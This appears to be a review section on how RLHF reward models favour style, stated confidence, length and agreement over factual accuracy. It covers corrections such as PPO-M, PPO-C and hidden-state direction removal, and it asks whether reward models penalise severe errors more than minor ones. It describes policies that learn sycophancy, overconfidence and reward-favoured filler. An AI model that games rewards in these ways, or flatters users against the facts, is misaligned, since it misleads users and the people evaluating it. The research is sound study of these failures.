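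### How a weak pattern becomes a strong one

Bharadwaj and colleagues isolated each feature by building pairs of answers that differed mainly in that feature. A language model rewrote an answer to add length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user or vagueness, then rewrote the result to remove that feature. The researchers compared the two rewritten versions so that any side effects of rewriting would appear in both. They built 100 pairs for each feature, asked three people to judge each pair, and scored the pairs with four reward models trained on the Skywork data.

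The reward models scored the structured version higher in 89.5% of pairs and the longer version higher in 60.1%. People preferred the structured version about as often, so the 89.5% doesn't show a difference between the models and people. Averaged over the five features, however, the correlation between having more of a feature and being preferred was +0.36 for the reward models and −0.12 for people, so the models' scores favored features that people mildly disliked. The difference was largest for jargon and vagueness, where the models' scores went against the majority preference in more than half the pairs.

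Ranking alone can turn a modest tendency into an almost universal one. A win rate of 65.5% corresponds to log-odds of 0.64. Suppose a reward model learns exactly this and adds 0.64 to the score of every structured answer. Its probabilities match the data, but whenever two answers are otherwise equal, it scores the structured one higher 100% of the time. Best-of-N sampling then always picks the structured answer. When training a policy with a penalty of strength $\beta$, the bonus multiplies the odds of a structured answer by

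$$e^{0.64/\beta}$$

which is about 1.9 for $\beta = 1$ and about 600 for $\beta = 0.1$.

The same bonus can put a false answer first if annotators often miss the error. Suppose one annotator in five notices the error in a structured answer and picks the plain, correct answer instead. The others miss it and pick the structured answer 65.5% of the time. Annotators then choose the false answer 52% of the time overall. A reward model that fits this rate scores the false answer only 0.1 higher, but still ranks it first every time.

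A reward model can also learn too large a bonus for visible features such as lists. A list looks much the same in a recipe as in a medical answer, so the model learns about lists from comparisons on many subjects. Factual errors have little in common, and recognising them takes knowledge of each subject. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that reward models use visible features as shortcuts. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes a similar problem in image classifiers, citing evidence that they exaggerated the links between gender and activity in their training data.

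Zhou and colleagues tested a reward model that had learned a strong penalty for hedging. On questions about capital cities, its average score was 4.03 for plain wording, 0.82 for expressions of certainty and −1.86 for expressions of doubt. Read as log-odds, the 5.89 gap between plain and hedged wording implies a 99.7% preference for plain wording. In the training data, annotators chose hedged text only 9% less often than plain text. But the test questions were unusually simple, and a hedge may deserve a larger penalty there than in a long answer.

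*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) argues that policy training strengthens another such bias, the tendency to agree with a user's false belief. In its account, training doesn't create this bias, so the cause must already be in the scores. When training changes the policy only slightly, the tendency grows if responses that agree with the user score higher on average than responses that correct the user, and shrinks if they score lower. With stronger training, a few responses with exceptionally high scores can reverse the direction of the change.

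### Stated confidence as a test

*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a reward model gives a higher score to a response that merely states more confidence. The researchers took response pairs from RewardBench and added a line such as "Confidence: 9" to the end of each response. They chose numbers at random from 7 to 10 for high confidence and from 0 to 3 for low confidence. The prompt explained the scale.

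They tested ArmoRM and Tulu 2 DPO. Tulu 2 DPO is a language model trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the model on comparisons without a separate reward model. The model's own probabilities provide an implicit score.

| Comparison | ArmoRM | Tulu 2 DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Same chosen response: prefers high confidence | 97% | 60% |
| Same rejected response: prefers high confidence | 87% | 59% |
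| No confidence stated: prefers the rejected response | 8% | 25% |
| Rejected with high confidence, chosen with low: prefers the rejected response | 59% | 36% |

One line of text reversed many of ArmoRM's rankings. The model's preference for high confidence was only slightly weaker when the response was bad.

#### Two corrections

Leng and colleagues' first correction, PPO-M, trains the reward model further on copies of each response with high and low confidence:

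$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\big(r_c^{\text{high}} - r_c^{\text{low}}\big) - \log\sigma\big(r_r^{\text{low}} - r_r^{\text{high}}\big)$$

Here $r_c$ and $r_r$ are the scores of the chosen and rejected responses. The loss trains the model to score high confidence above low confidence in chosen responses, and the reverse in rejected ones. With this loss, one reward model scored high confidence above low confidence for 38% of rejected responses, down from 94%. The share also fell for chosen responses, from 97% to 64%, although the loss was meant to favor high confidence there. Accuracy on the original pairs hardly changed.

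The other correction, PPO-C, leaves the reward model alone and adjusts the score during policy training:

$$R = \hat r + 2(\hat r - \bar r)(s - 0.5)$$

Here $\hat r$ is the response's score with the confidence line removed, $\bar r$ is a running average of such scores, and $s$ is the stated confidence from 0 to 1. If the average is 1, a response that scores 3 gets an adjusted score of 4.6 with 90% confidence and 1.4 with 10% confidence. A response that scores −1 gets −2.6 with 90% confidence and 0.6 with 10% confidence, so admitting doubt raises the adjusted score when the original score is below average.

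The researchers trained policies with both methods and compared them with ordinary PPO. The table gives results for Llama 3 8B when it answered without writing out its reasoning. CommonsenseQA is a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. AUC, also called AUROC, here measures how well stated confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones, with 0.5 as chance.

| Training | CommonsenseQA, calibration error | CommonsenseQA, AUC | TruthfulQA, calibration error | TruthfulQA, AUC |
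|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 17.3% | 0.58 | 42.5% | 0.54 |
| PPO-M | 12.1% | 0.56 | 39.9% | 0.58 |
| PPO-C | 4.6% | 0.58 | 34.9% | 0.49 |

Both corrections lowered the calibration error, but in these tests the policies' confidence was still little better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. The corrections seem to have lowered confidence in general without making it a much better guide to which answers were wrong.

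Neither PPO-M nor PPO-C uses factual labels. PPO-M treats the chosen response as the one that should state high confidence, and PPO-C does the same for any response that scores above average. A polished error that annotators preferred would therefore earn a reward for stating high confidence. PPO-C also compares scores across prompts, even though the Bradley-Terry loss allows all the scores for a prompt to shift by an arbitrary constant. If all the answers to one prompt happen to score high, PPO-C encourages confidence in the wrong ones too.

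### Changing the data or the hidden states

Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to remove the biases by adding training pairs. They took comparisons in which neither response had a given feature, rewrote the rejected response to include it, and kept the original winner. After further training on these pairs, the models disagreed with the human majority on 32.5% of the test pairs, down from 39.4%. Most of the improvement came from vagueness and jargon. Disagreement about structure rose from 12.6% to 17.3%, because the models had already favored structure about as much as people did and now favored it too little.

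Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, changed the reward models' internal representations instead. They started with five reward models, including several of the best public ones, and added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to some answers. Hedging the correct answer lowered accuracy by an average of 22.6%. When both answers were wrong and only one was hedged, each model usually preferred the unhedged one.

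Their correction has three steps:

1. Record the reward model's last hidden state for many answers, each with and without the hedge.
2. Subtract the average for direct answers from the average for hedged ones, and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction $p$ that represents hedging.
3. Remove that direction from the hidden state $h$ of every new response before computing its score:

$$h' = h - \alpha\,(p \cdot h)\,p$$

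With $\alpha = 1$, the hidden state has no component left along $p$. In a reward model with a linear last layer, the score changes by $-\alpha\,(p\cdot h)(w\cdot p)$, where $w$ is the layer's weight vector. The correction therefore raises or lowers the score in proportion to how strongly the hidden state indicates hedging.

After the correction, the models still scored direct answers higher than hedged ones on questions where they had ranked the direct answers correctly, but now scored hedged answers higher where they had ranked the direct answers wrongly. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed at 70.1%.

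#### Confidence and correctness

Fein and colleagues also repeated a version of Leng's test with the confidence labels low, medium and high. For each question, they checked whether the reward model scored the correct answer highest and which label it preferred on that answer. They then calculated the Spearman correlation between the two, which compares rank orders and is 0 when they are unrelated. A high correlation means the model favours confidence mainly on questions it gets right. For this test, they removed the directions associated with the confidence labels.

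| Reward model | Original | $\alpha = 0.5$ | $\alpha = 1$ | $\alpha = 1.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.01 |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| AllenAI, Llama 8B | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.13 | −0.01 |
| OpenAssistant, DeBERTa | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

The correction doubled the correlation for one model, but at the same strength it removed most of the correlation for the two Llama models. Fein and colleagues argue that this happened because the Llama models' preference for confidence was already tied to whether they knew the answer, so removing that preference also removed useful information. Developers would need questions with known answers to choose the right strength for each model.

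#### Length

Some newer reward models are biased against long answers rather than towards them. Fein and colleagues paired wrong solutions to mathematics word problems with correct ones of similar length (about 170 words) and with wordy correct ones (about 480 words). The older OpenAssistant model favoured the wordy solutions. Several newer models, whose developers had tried to remove length bias, picked the wrong solution more often when the correct one was wordy. Removing a direction for length reduced both the bias towards wordy solutions and the bias against them. It also raised average accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8% in best-of-64 selection on similar problems.

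On questions the reward models could otherwise answer, they sided with a user's wrong suggestion 24% to 63% of the time. The method didn't work here, because removing a direction for agreement couldn't reduce this error without side effects, such as less agreement with users who were right.

### Adding factual labels

If annotators miss errors, developers can label factual accuracy separately. Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, had GPT-4o-mini mark each response in the Skywork comparisons as factual or not. When the chosen response was false and the rejected one was factual, they swapped the preference labels. They also added pairs with invented errors. They trained policies with DPO, adding a margin on pairs where only one response was factual.

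Ordinary DPO raised the rate of false responses in five of seven language models. In Qwen2 7B, it rose from 18.2% to 23.8%, whereas the new method lowered it to 8.2%. The new method beat ordinary DPO in all seven models, although Gemma 2 2B still did worse than before training. GPT-4o-mini both labelled the training data and judged these results, so the policies may partly have learned to match its judgments. TruthfulQA has its own answer key, so the results on it are better evidence. Qwen2.5 14B's accuracy in picking the single correct answer there rose from 50.0% to 58.5%.

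#### Rewards for factuality

Other developers reward a policy directly for factual answers. Amatya, Setty and colleagues compared five methods that use factual rewards or labels in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026). They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with each method and tested it on short questions and long answers. Almost none of the results were significantly better than the original model's. The researchers concluded that the rewards favored length, format or brevity instead of factuality.

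One method, FactGRPO, splits a long answer into separate claims and checks each against evidence. If $S$ of $T$ claims have support, the main part of the reward is

$$\frac{S}{1+T}$$

An answer with five claims, all supported, gets 0.83, and one with 20 gets 0.95, so adding true statements that don't answer the question raises this part of the reward. A separate term for relevance had little influence, and 36% of the method's biographies contained such filler.

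FAITH has the opposite problem. Its reward accepts an answer that appears anywhere within the answer key, which favours very short answers. The trained policy had the highest precision on biographies, with 37.4% of its claims supported, but it averaged only 0.6 claims per biography. Its accuracy on TruthfulQA fell from 41.6% to 17.0%.

KnowRL gives 2 points for a correct answer, 1 for declining to answer and −1 for a wrong answer. If the chance of being right is $p$, answering scores $3p-1$ on average, which is better than declining only when $p$ is above two-thirds. This incentive is sensible for short questions, but most of the reward stopped working on open-ended prompts. Answers to those prompts became longer, and the share of supported claims in biographies fell from 35.1% to 28.1%.

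Amatya and colleagues trained each method once, with smaller budgets than the original papers used, so the methods might do better at full scale. The measurements are also uncertain. Two of the researchers checked 300 claims by hand. Among the claims on which they agreed, 97% of the automatic checker's acceptances were correct, but only 65% of its rejections were. Changing the source of evidence affected the results more than changing the training method did.

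### Is a preference for style a mistake?

People have good reasons to value style, since a clear layout makes an answer easier to read and use. In *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (2026), participants agreed about equally often with a human's and an AI's comments on individual sentences, but overall, 43.9% preferred the AI's set of comments and 23.4% the human's. The paper attributes this preference to the AI's style and structure. A reward model that ignored layout would predict such choices badly.

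No single bonus or penalty for detail or caution would suit everyone, because the right amount also depends on the reader and the setting. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, points out that one user may want a detailed answer that another finds too long, and that people may value caution in a safety-critical setting but dislike it in casual conversation.

Style can be evidence of accuracy. Hosking and colleagues found fewer factual errors, by their own labels, in texts written in complex language. A reward model that can't check a claim might reasonably give some weight to how the answer is written.

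These arguments support using style to choose between equally accurate answers, but not letting it outweigh a factual error. Under Fein and colleagues' standard, a direct correct answer should score at least as high as a hedged correct one, followed by a hedged wrong answer and then a direct wrong one. Direct wording may therefore raise a score only when the answer is correct. To meet this standard, a reward model has to distinguish correct answers from wrong ones, and developers can test that only on questions whose answers they can check.

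## Do worse errors lose more points?

Suppose a user asks how to treat a burn. One answer gives the wrong year for the invention of the adhesive bandage, and another tells the user to put ice directly on the burn, which can damage the skin further. A correctness test counts one error in each answer, but the errors differ in severity, which is how serious a mistake is for the reader.

No published study appears to test directly whether reward models trained on comparisons take more points off for serious errors than for minor ones. The nearest tests, mostly on translation, suggest that scoring models often react more to easily noticed slips than to serious errors.

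Severity is separate from the number of errors. *Fine-Grained Reward Optimization for Machine Translation using Error Severity Mappings* (Ramos, Almeida and colleagues, 2024) shows two translations with the same quality score of 70, one with several minor errors and the other with major errors that could stop a reader from understanding it. Severity is also separate from visibility, the share of readers who notice a mistake, because someone without medical training may see nothing wrong with the ice. It also differs from misranking size, which describes a reward model's scores, and from what Shang and colleagues call harmful errors, which harm training.

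Researchers define severity in different ways. *ERRORQUAKE* (2026) uses a nine-level scale from 0 to 4 for answers to factual questions. A date that is off by one but wouldn't mislead a careful reader gets 0.5, and a wrong middle name in an otherwise correct answer gets 1. These levels depend mostly on how far the answer is from the truth. *Specification-Aware Machine Translation and Evaluation for Purpose Alignment* (2025) defines critical errors partly by their consequences, such as health risks or financial losses. The two approaches can rate the same error differently. For example, a misplaced decimal point in a dose is a one-character error that could kill someone.

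### Why a comparison has no severity label

Suppose the correct answer about burns beats each of the flawed ones in 100 out of 100 comparisons. We can't tell from these wins alone which error is worse, just as we couldn't if one answer had an obvious spelling mistake and another had an obvious dosing mistake.

Annotators can show which error is worse by comparing the two flawed answers. Suppose they prefer the wrong-date answer to the ice answer in all 100 comparisons. If we add half an imaginary win to each side of every pair to keep the scores finite, the best-fitting scores are about 4.6 for the correct answer, 0 for the wrong-date answer and −4.6 for the ice answer. The order is now right, and the ice answer loses twice as many points as the wrong-date answer. But that ratio comes only from the order of the three answers, so it would be the same whether the ice caused a blister or a permanent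 injury.

### A test with matched errors

A direct test would use three versions of the same response: one with no error, one with a minor error and one with a serious error. Each error should replace a true detail of about the same length, in the same place and in the same style. The reward model scores all three, and researchers divide each drop in score by the model's usual spread:

$$d_{\text{minor}} = \frac{r_{\text{correct}} - r_{\text{minor}}}{s} \qquad\qquad d_{\text{serious}} = \frac{r_{\text{correct}} - r_{\text{serious}}}{s}$$

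Here $s$ is the standard deviation of the model's scores across ordinary responses to the same prompt. The table shows two invented reward models:

| Model | Correct | Minor error | Serious error | Spread | Minor drop | Serious drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.0 | 5.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 1.5 | 0.75 |

Both models rank the correct version first, so both would have perfect pairwise accuracy. Only model A takes more points off for the serious error.

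The test also needs to control for how easy the errors are to spot, because a larger drop in score for serious errors could simply reflect that the model detected them more often. Researchers could ask readers to find the errors, then compare minor and serious errors that readers find equally often. They would also need a fourth version in which one true detail replaces another, because any edit can move the score a little.

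### Graded errors in translation

Karpinska, Raj and colleagues (2022), in *DEMETR*, came closest to this design. They studied translation metrics, which are programs that score translations. They took about 1,000 machine translations into English from ten languages and changed them in 35 ways, one change at a time. They classed most kinds of change as minor, major or critical. To compare metrics with different scales, they divided each drop in score by the drop for an empty translation:

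$$z = \frac{\text{score of original} - \text{score with error}}{\text{score of original} - \text{score of empty translation}}$$

A $z$ of 0.1 means that the error lowered the score a tenth as much as deleting the whole translation did. For the metrics based on neural networks, $z$ was between 0.004 and 0.07 for a wrong number, which the researchers classed as a critical error, and between 0.09 and 0.72 for repeating the last word four times, a minor error. All of these metrics therefore penalised the repetition more than the wrong number.

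Like a reward model, the metric COMET-QE scores a translation without seeing a correct one. Its $z$ was 0.41 when two neighbouring words were in the wrong order but only 0.16 when the translation said the opposite of the original. Its developers had trained it on translations in which people had marked the errors, but this didn't guarantee sensible penalties.

Some errors are easier to see than others, which could explain much of this. Anyone can see a repeated word, but a reader needs the original text to know that a consulate opened in 1979 and not 1997. The changes also differed in how much text they affected. Lowercasing a whole sentence alters more of it than changing one number, and the metric BERTScore penalised lowercasing far more, with a $z$ of 0.33 against 0.044.

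A newer metric, MetricX-24 QE, did better in a different kind of test. Its score normally drifts as a text gets longer. *Penalizing Length* (2025) put one error in the first segment of a passage and then added correct segments. A major error greatly reduced the drift and a minor error hardly affected it, which suggests that the metric responds much more strongly to major errors. A second metric, a fine-tuned version of AutoMQM, showed no consistent difference between major and minor errors.

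These metrics are scoring models, but none is a reward model trained on people's choices between chatbot answers. Their results show that a scoring model can rank nearly every correct text above its flawed version and still get the relative penalties wrong.

### Do reward models represent degrees of error?

Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Preference Representations*, froze scalar reward models and trained a small classifier on each model's last hidden state to predict labels that people had given the responses. One set of labels was "incorrect", "partially correct" and "correct", and another was "harmful", "slightly harmful" and "harmless".

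In the main comparison, the models' accuracy ranged from 27% to 52% for three levels of correctness and from 46% to 87% for three levels of harm. GPM-Llama-3.1-8B had the best average, scoring 51.5% for correctness and 87.3% for harm. When the classifier had to separate only two levels, the same model scored 72.6% for correctness and 90.9% for harm. Adding a middle level therefore lowered its accuracy by about 21 points for correctness but by less than 4 for harm. Reward models seem to be better at distinguishing slightly harmful text from very harmful text than a partly wrong answer from a completely wrong one.

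This doesn't show that the scores reflect severity. The classifier learns its own weights for the hidden state, while the score uses the reward model's weights $w$. If the hidden states of slightly and very harmful responses differ only along a direction $p$ for which $w \cdot p = 0$, a classifier can separate the responses perfectly even though their scores are the same. The label "partially correct" also mixes severity with the number of errors, since it could describe an answer with one serious mistake or several small ones.

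### Planted errors in long answers

In *Long-form RewardBench*, Huang, He and colleagues (2026) tested whether reward models detect an error in a long answer. They used Gemini 2.5 to answer 100 prompts at eight lengths, from 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. They made the rejected version by inserting a false statement or a harmful phrase. To control for the effect of the insertion itself, they made the chosen version by inserting a similar but true or harmless statement at the same point. GPT-4o wrote the factual insertions to fit the surrounding text, and the harmful phrases were based on a list of common safety problems.

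The test had 7,200 pairs, each probably containing a single error at one of several positions. There was one insertion for every 1,000 tokens, so the eight lengths give 1 + 2 + … + 8 = 36 insertions per prompt. With 100 prompts and two kinds of error, the total is 36 × 100 × 2 = 7,200, which matches the number of pairs.

The researchers tested one scalar reward model, Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, and one language-model judge, GPT-4o:

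| Model | Effect of answer length | Effect of error position |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork (scalar) | Accuracy depended on length much less than GPT-4o's did | Most accurate when the error was near the end |
| GPT-4o (judge) | Fairly accurate at 1,000 to 2,000 tokens, then generally worse | Less accurate when the error was in the middle than at the beginning or end |

Huang and colleagues suggest that the Skywork model attends mostly to later text because the two texts in each training pair start with the same prompt and differ only afterwards. It may also do so because it computes its score from the hidden state at the last token. In either case, an error's position could affect the score more than its severity. A wrong date in the last paragraph might lower the score even when a harmful instruction in the first does not.

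The test counts only which version scored higher, and it doesn't grade errors by severity. Comparing the results for false statements and harmful phrases wouldn't show whether worse errors lose more points, because the two kinds of insertion also differ in style and in how well they fit the text. Planted errors are also usually easier to detect than natural ones, as *RewardBench 2* found for short answers.

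### Medicine and mathematics

Medical researchers have built detailed severity scales, but they use them to grade chatbots' advice rather than to train reward models. In *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a panel of experts scored possible actions for each case from 1 (inappropriate) to 9 (appropriate). Recommending an action scored 1 counts as a severe harm, and so does leaving out one scored 9. In the same way, scores of 2 and 8 mark moderate harms, and 3 and 7 mild ones. An automatic grader checks which actions a response covers, and the final score gives more weight to severe harms.

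That grading did not involve a reward model, but researchers could use the same cases to build matched errors. To test an omission, such as leaving out the advice to call an ambulance, they would have to replace the deleted advice with harmless text of the same length, because deleting it also makes the answer shorter.

In formal mathematics, severity has little meaning, because a computer either accepts a proof or rejects it. *FormalRewardBench* (Ulusan, Akbudak and colleagues, 2026) pairs 250 correct proofs with incorrect attempts of five kinds, such as a proof with one wrong variable or a long proof with flawed reasoning. Claude Opus 4.5, the best of the language models tested as judges, picked the correct proof in both presentation orders 59.8% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. The five kinds differ in how hard the error is to spot, so the benchmark tests the effect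 of an error's visibility more than its severity.

Petukhova and Kochmar (2026), in *Towards Reward Modeling for AI Tutors in Math Mistake Remediation*, scored tutors' replies on eight qualities with different weights. For example, finding the student's mistake had a weight of 1 and an encouraging tone had a weight of 0.05. They ranked the replies by total score and trained scalar Bradley-Terry reward models on pairs from the rankings and on artificial pairs. The best model agreed with people on 74% of test pairs, ahead of larger general-purpose reward models. However, turning the totals into pairs keeps only which reply scored higher, so the weights affect only the order of the replies.

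### Three ways to teach severity

#### Rating correctness on a scale

The simplest method is to collect one correctness rating per response and train the reward model to predict it. In *ERRORQUAKE*, two language-model judges score each answer against a reference, and a third scores it if their scores differ by more than one point. This takes two or three model calls per answer, plus the work of writing a reference.

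People's overall ratings seem to reflect severity. *Error Span Annotation* (2024) reports that ratings of translations had a correlation of −0.52 with the number of major errors marked in them and −0.20 with the number of minor ones. Part of the difference may come from the method, because people who have just marked an error as major are likely to take it into account in their rating.

A single rating can't show whether a response lost points for one serious mistake or several small ones. The rating also depends on whether the rater noticed any mistakes.

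#### Marking errors sentence by sentence

Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *From Faithfulness to Correctness*, trained a reward model to judge every sentence of an answer. It is a language model that writes out its judgement, not a scalar reward model. For each sentence, it first checks whether the documents provided support the claim, then assesses whether the claim is true. These two judgements can differ. If a document says George Orwell's *1984* was published in 1949, a sentence that says he wrote it in 1949 seems to match the document but is wrong, because he wrote it in 1948.

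The researchers tested whether the model could find the worst of about four answers to the same question, meaning the one with the largest share of false sentences. They compared it with a model trained on one correctness score per answer and another trained on sentence labels alone:

| Training | Found the worst answer | F1 score for false sentences |
|---|---|---|
| One score per answer | 32.2% | 0.256 |
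| Sentence labels | 34.8% | 0.319 |
| Sentence labels with reasoning | 36.4% | 0.338 |
| The same, plus reinforcement learning | 36.9% | 0.345 |

The F1 score combines how many of the false sentences a model finds with how many of the sentences it flags are really false. A perfect score is 1. Guessing among four answers would find the worst one about 25% of the time, so all the models did only modestly better than chance. With 214 questions, each percentage in the middle column has a standard error of about three points, so the differences between the models could be due to chance.

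Even a perfect result wouldn't show that the model's scores reflect the severity of errors, because the test counts every false sentence equally. If one ten-sentence answer about burns recommends ice but is otherwise correct (10% false), and another has wrong dates in three sentences (30% false), the test treats the answer with the wrong dates as worse.

Labeling sentences takes a lot of work. For each of 93,322 sentences, one annotator checked it against the documents, and another researched whether it was true and wrote down a reason. Training then took about 3,600 GPU-hours. When Ma and colleagues trained a policy with both the sentence-level model and a separate preference model, the number of answers with no false sentences rose from 48 to 59 out of 94 on difficult questions and from 66 to 86 out of 100 on easier ones. On the difficult questions, training with the sentence-level model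 alone produced 50 such answers, and training with the preference model alone produced 53. GPT-4.1 judged all these answers.

Annotators can also mark the severity of each error, but they often mark it too low. *Beyond Prompts* (2026) found that both people and language models substantially underrated major errors in translations, often detecting an error but labelling it as minor. One language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, did the opposite and reported about six major errors per passage, roughly six times as many as experts did.

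#### Weighting errors by harm

Once someone has marked the errors, developers can subtract more points for the worse ones, but they have to decide how many. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021) set the widely used weights of 1 for a minor translation error and 5 for a major one. The researchers tried weights from 1 to 10 for major errors and chose 5 because it gave stable results and still separated the translation systems well, so the weight isn't a measure of how much worse a major error is for a reader. The researchers also dropped the "critical" level because they expected annotators to disagree about it.

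The choice of weights can change which response wins. If a minor error loses 1 point and a major error loses 5, a translation with six minor errors loses 6 points and ranks below one with a single major error. *Specification-Aware Machine Translation and Evaluation for Purpose Alignment* gives weights of 1, 10 and 100 for minor, major and critical errors. With those weights, the translation with the major error loses 10 points, so the one with six minor errors ranks higher.

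Ramos and colleagues tested several sets of weights as rewards for training a translation model. A separate model, xCOMET, marked the errors and their severity, and each word's reward depended on its mark. The last column shows English-to-French translation quality on COMET22, an automatic metric. The score before this training was 86.01.

| Weights | Correct | Minor | Major | Critical | Quality |
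|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All errors equal | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 85.87 |
| Standard translation weights | 0 | −1 | −5 | −25 | 85.97 |
| Gradual, positive | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 87.17 |
| Gradual, negative | −1 | −2 | −4 | −8 | 85.90 |
| Steep, positive | 25 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 82.20 |

The standard weights worked barely better than treating all errors equally. The best set penalised critical errors only somewhat more than minor ones. A critical error scored 7 points below a correct word, and a minor error scored 4 points below. The weights that best describe harm to a reader may therefore be poor rewards for training. The researchers suggest that sudden jumps between rewards make training unstable. They measured average quality, so the results don't show whether any of the weights reduced the number of critical errors.

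Marking errors during training is also slow. xCOMET took about 0.08 seconds per token, compared with 0.0002 for a simple measure of word overlap. In a human evaluation of 200 translations, word-by-word rewards did about as well as one xCOMET score per sentence. In a second evaluation that included longer texts, they scored 2.3 points higher out of 100.

Some developers set the weights by judgement. *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (2026) describes a reward that subtracts 3 points for advice that is unsafe for the patient's condition, 2 for an invented fact and 1.5 for underestimating how urgent a case is. Within each of two groups of errors, only the worst error counts. This avoids penalising related mistakes twice, but a response loses no extra points for a second invented fact.

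Jiang, Khodabande and colleagues (2026), in *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment*, trained a scalar reward model to account for severity without new human labels. The model takes a safety policy as input along with the conversation. They used language models to list kinds of violation from worst to mildest, then wrote strict policies that ban most of them and lenient ones that ban only the worst. They trained the reward model to give the same response a lower score under the strict policy than under the lenient one.

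On new pairs of this kind, accuracy was 58% without the severity training and 76% with it. The test pairs came from the same process as the training pairs, and the two items in each pair had the same response but different policies. In a separate test on pairs of responses from which people had chosen the safer one, accuracy rose from 66% to 77%. That result is the best evidence here that severity labels can help a scalar reward model recognise the worse of two responses. But accuracy measures only whether the model ranks the two responses correctly, so a model could score well while taking almost as many points off for a mild insult as for instructions to build a bomb.
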